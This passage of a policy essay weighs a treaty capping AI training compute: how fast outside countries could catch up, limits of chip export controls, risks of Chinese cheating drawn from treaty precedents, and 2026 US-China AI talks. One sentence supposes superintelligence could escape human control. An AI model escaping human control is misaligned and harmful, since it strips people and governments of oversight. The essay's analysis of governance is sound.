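If China refused to join, the United States could still form a group with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Together they control most of the advanced chip supply chain. They could enforce a cap on their own companies, and they could probably make data centres in the Emirates or Malaysia follow it by threatening to withhold new chips.

They could not make China follow the cap by threatening to withhold the best chips, because they already withhold them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Finke put the American lead at about seven months, within the range of two to eight months in comparisons made in 2026.

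China has enough chips to use that time. If one company assembled the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, about a tenth of what Chinese companies together owned at the end of 2025, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. A run of that size is a hundred times the cap in the Scher agreement. Meanwhile, the group's members would have given up their main advantage, a much larger supply of chips for training.

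After that, the group would also lose influence over other countries. If a host state accepted the cap, the Chinese models on the market would be better than anything the American firms it hosts could offer. The state would still need American chips, but its companies would want permission to use them the way Chinese developers did.

A group without China could probably sustain a short pause while its members fixed a particular problem. It could also adopt rules that place little burden on developers, such as protecting model weights from theft. A long halt would become less attractive to the group's members as Chinese developers caught up, unless the members were worried enough about the danger to accept falling behind.

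An agreement between the United States and China alone would last longer, but not indefinitely. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years if nobody enforces the rules elsewhere.

### How long an outsider would need

Suppose a country outside the agreement owns 10,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, they would have cost a little over $300 million. Even the lowest estimate of how many AI chips smugglers took to China in 2024 was 10,000. Together the chips perform

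10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times as many as Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek's R1, would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days

That leaves members several months to discover the run and respond. But Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a year later the outsider could train an equally capable model on the same chips in about 96 days. The last column of the table shows how the same improvement affects the largest cluster that anyone could own without monitoring.

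| Years of progress | 10,000 chips, matching a run that now takes 10²⁶ operations | 16 chips, matching a run that now takes 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 days | 1,808 days |
| 1 | 96 days | 603 days |
| 2 | 32 days | 201 days |
| 3 | 11 days | 67 days |

Export controls can't offset this for long. To keep the run at 289 days, members would have to cut the outsider from 10,000 chips to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two, but export controls only block new chips and don't remove the ones it already has. Finke's four-month notice period would also become too long. If members discovered the outsider only as a 96-day run began, the run would end before any member's notice expired.

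Progress might be slower under an agreement, because many of the researchers who find better methods work in the United States and China, where the research would be illegal. But it might be much faster than threefold a year. Barnett cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year, which would cut the 289 days to about five.

### What governments could not undo

Barnett lists other ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classifies each by how easily they could reverse it. A state that refuses inspectors can later admit them, and governments that have neglected enforcement can start enforcing. Scattered chips are difficult to recover. Better training methods are almost impossible to take back once people know them, and so is a dangerous model once somebody has trained it. Even if its developer deleted every copy, a rival government could not be sure of that.

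Leverage is most useful for the first kind of problem. A threat to withhold chips might persuade a government to admit inspectors, but no threat can undo what researchers have already learned. This is a good reason for governments to use leverage early if they intend to use it at all, though it depends on Barnett's judgment that such models could be catastrophically dangerous.

Developers might adapt to the rules by learning to train one large model across many small clusters, each below the 16-chip limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, but a skilled developer might evade the traffic checks. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips, so lengthy public negotiations could leave more hidden chips for inspectors to find.

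### Whether China would cheat

Many opponents of an agreement expect China to cheat while democracies comply. An American company that trained an illegal model would have to hide it from journalists, shareholders and courts, and its employees could report it to Congress. A Chinese laboratory could train one inside a military base, and the government could imprison anyone who talked.

The Montreal Protocol provides some evidence for this worry. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned worldwide since 2010, had been rising for about five years. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using it to make insulating foam. Beijing probably had not ordered this, and emissions fell quickly after it cracked down. But the cheating went on for years in a country that had accepted the treaty.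 Scientists found it only because CFC-11 escapes into air that anyone can sample, and a training run leaves no such trace.

Supporters reply that inspectors only have to find enough chips to prevent a large secret run, or to catch it before it ends. If they missed one per cent of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, about 10,000 H100s' worth would stay hidden, the amount in the example above. The same share of what the five largest American owners had is about 140,000, which could finish that run in three weeks. Chinese officials therefore have at least as much reason to fear cheating as American officials do. Scher and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they reject a system in which owners volunteer their chips for monitoring.

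Another reply is that cheating would endanger the cheater. If superintelligence could escape human control, a secret Chinese project would threaten people in Beijing as much as in Washington. But this would deter only leaders who believed it. A government might instead think its own scientists were careful enough, or plan to stop just short of the danger and keep a military advantage.

Members could also resume training if they caught a country cheating, so that country might gain only a short lead. The United States did something similar with the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. It withdrew in August 2019 and tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days later. Russia had deployed its own missile by then, so the American option to resume did not prevent the violation or make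 Russia reverse it.

The option to resume also has a drawback in the Scher agreement. Members keep their chips, so an honest member could restart quickly, but so could a cheat that expelled the inspectors. Scher and colleagues say that if members dismantled their chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to let members keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

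These replies make cheating slower, easier to detect and less rewarding, but they don't remove the risk. Reducing it might be enough for a government that considers unrestrained competition more dangerous. A government that doubts the danger of superintelligence could refuse to sign over even a small chance of Chinese cheating.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China now hold talks on AI, but neither has proposed a limit on training. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a meeting in Manhattan a few days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc,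 *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi approved the incident channel at their summit in Washington that week and scheduled another AI dialogue for November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The White House and the Chinese government both described the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both leaders rejected calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026)).

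Bessent set out the American position on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to compete while exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)), but told NBC News that both leaders thought some minimal framework would be good. Asked what he meant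 by minimal, he said they had not discussed definitions (B.T.'s *Trump* (2026)).

Their most specific agreement in Shenzhen was on military AI. Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi and Biden's 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

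China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, alongside its talks with Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). A UN-led approach would give China many potential allies among developing countries. It would also make the Scher agreement awkward to start, because two governments control that agreement's council.

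An incident channel and shared testing methods resemble the transparency measures Scher and colleagues would start with. They require little of either side and involve no inspections, so agreeing to them is weak evidence that either side would accept a cap.

### Chips as a bargaining offer

American chip controls could help bring about an agreement, because Washington could offer to lift them. Under the Scher agreement, export controls apply mainly to non-members, so joining could give Chinese companies access to Nvidia's best chips for permitted uses. American officials would have less reason to object to the sales, since the chips would go to data centres that American inspectors could visit.

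The offer of American chips is less attractive to China than it was. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, Blackwell chips might still tempt Beijing, but it has told its companies to do without American chips and will hesitate to make them dependent again.

Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would honour an agreement. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the defence bill now before Congress would limit what the president could offer. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a cap on training was another way of holding their country back, particularly since the US government publicly insists on staying ahead.

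A cap would affect the United States and China unequally. It would stop American companies from using their larger supply of chips to train better models, which is a concession to China. But those companies could still use the chips to run far more copies of existing models than China could without more chips of its own. Washington might have to relax its chip export controls to make the cap acceptable, and each relaxation would leave China with more computing power if the agreement later collapsed.

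US export controls on chips have also made verification harder. A company that bought smuggled chips has no accurate sales records for them, and it has reason to hide them from inspectors and perhaps from its own government. Beijing might therefore be unable to provide a complete list of chips even if it wanted to. Negotiators could offer an amnesty to owners who declared smuggled chips, but Washington would then be forgiving people it had spent years trying to prosecute.

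As China builds its own chip industry, more of the world's chips will come from factories that the United States and its allies do not control. Inspectors can count the chips leaving TSMC if Taiwan agrees, but they would need Beijing's permission to count those leaving SMIC or Huawei's suppliers. Denying China chips may therefore make it harder to check whether China has kept its promises, though it may also gain time and give Washington something to offer.

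Some of this distrust might ease if the two governments started small. Washington could license a limited number of chips for one Chinese data centre on condition that American inspectors could visit it, and admit Chinese inspectors to a comparable American site. No published account of the talks suggests that either government has proposed this. They could do so in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
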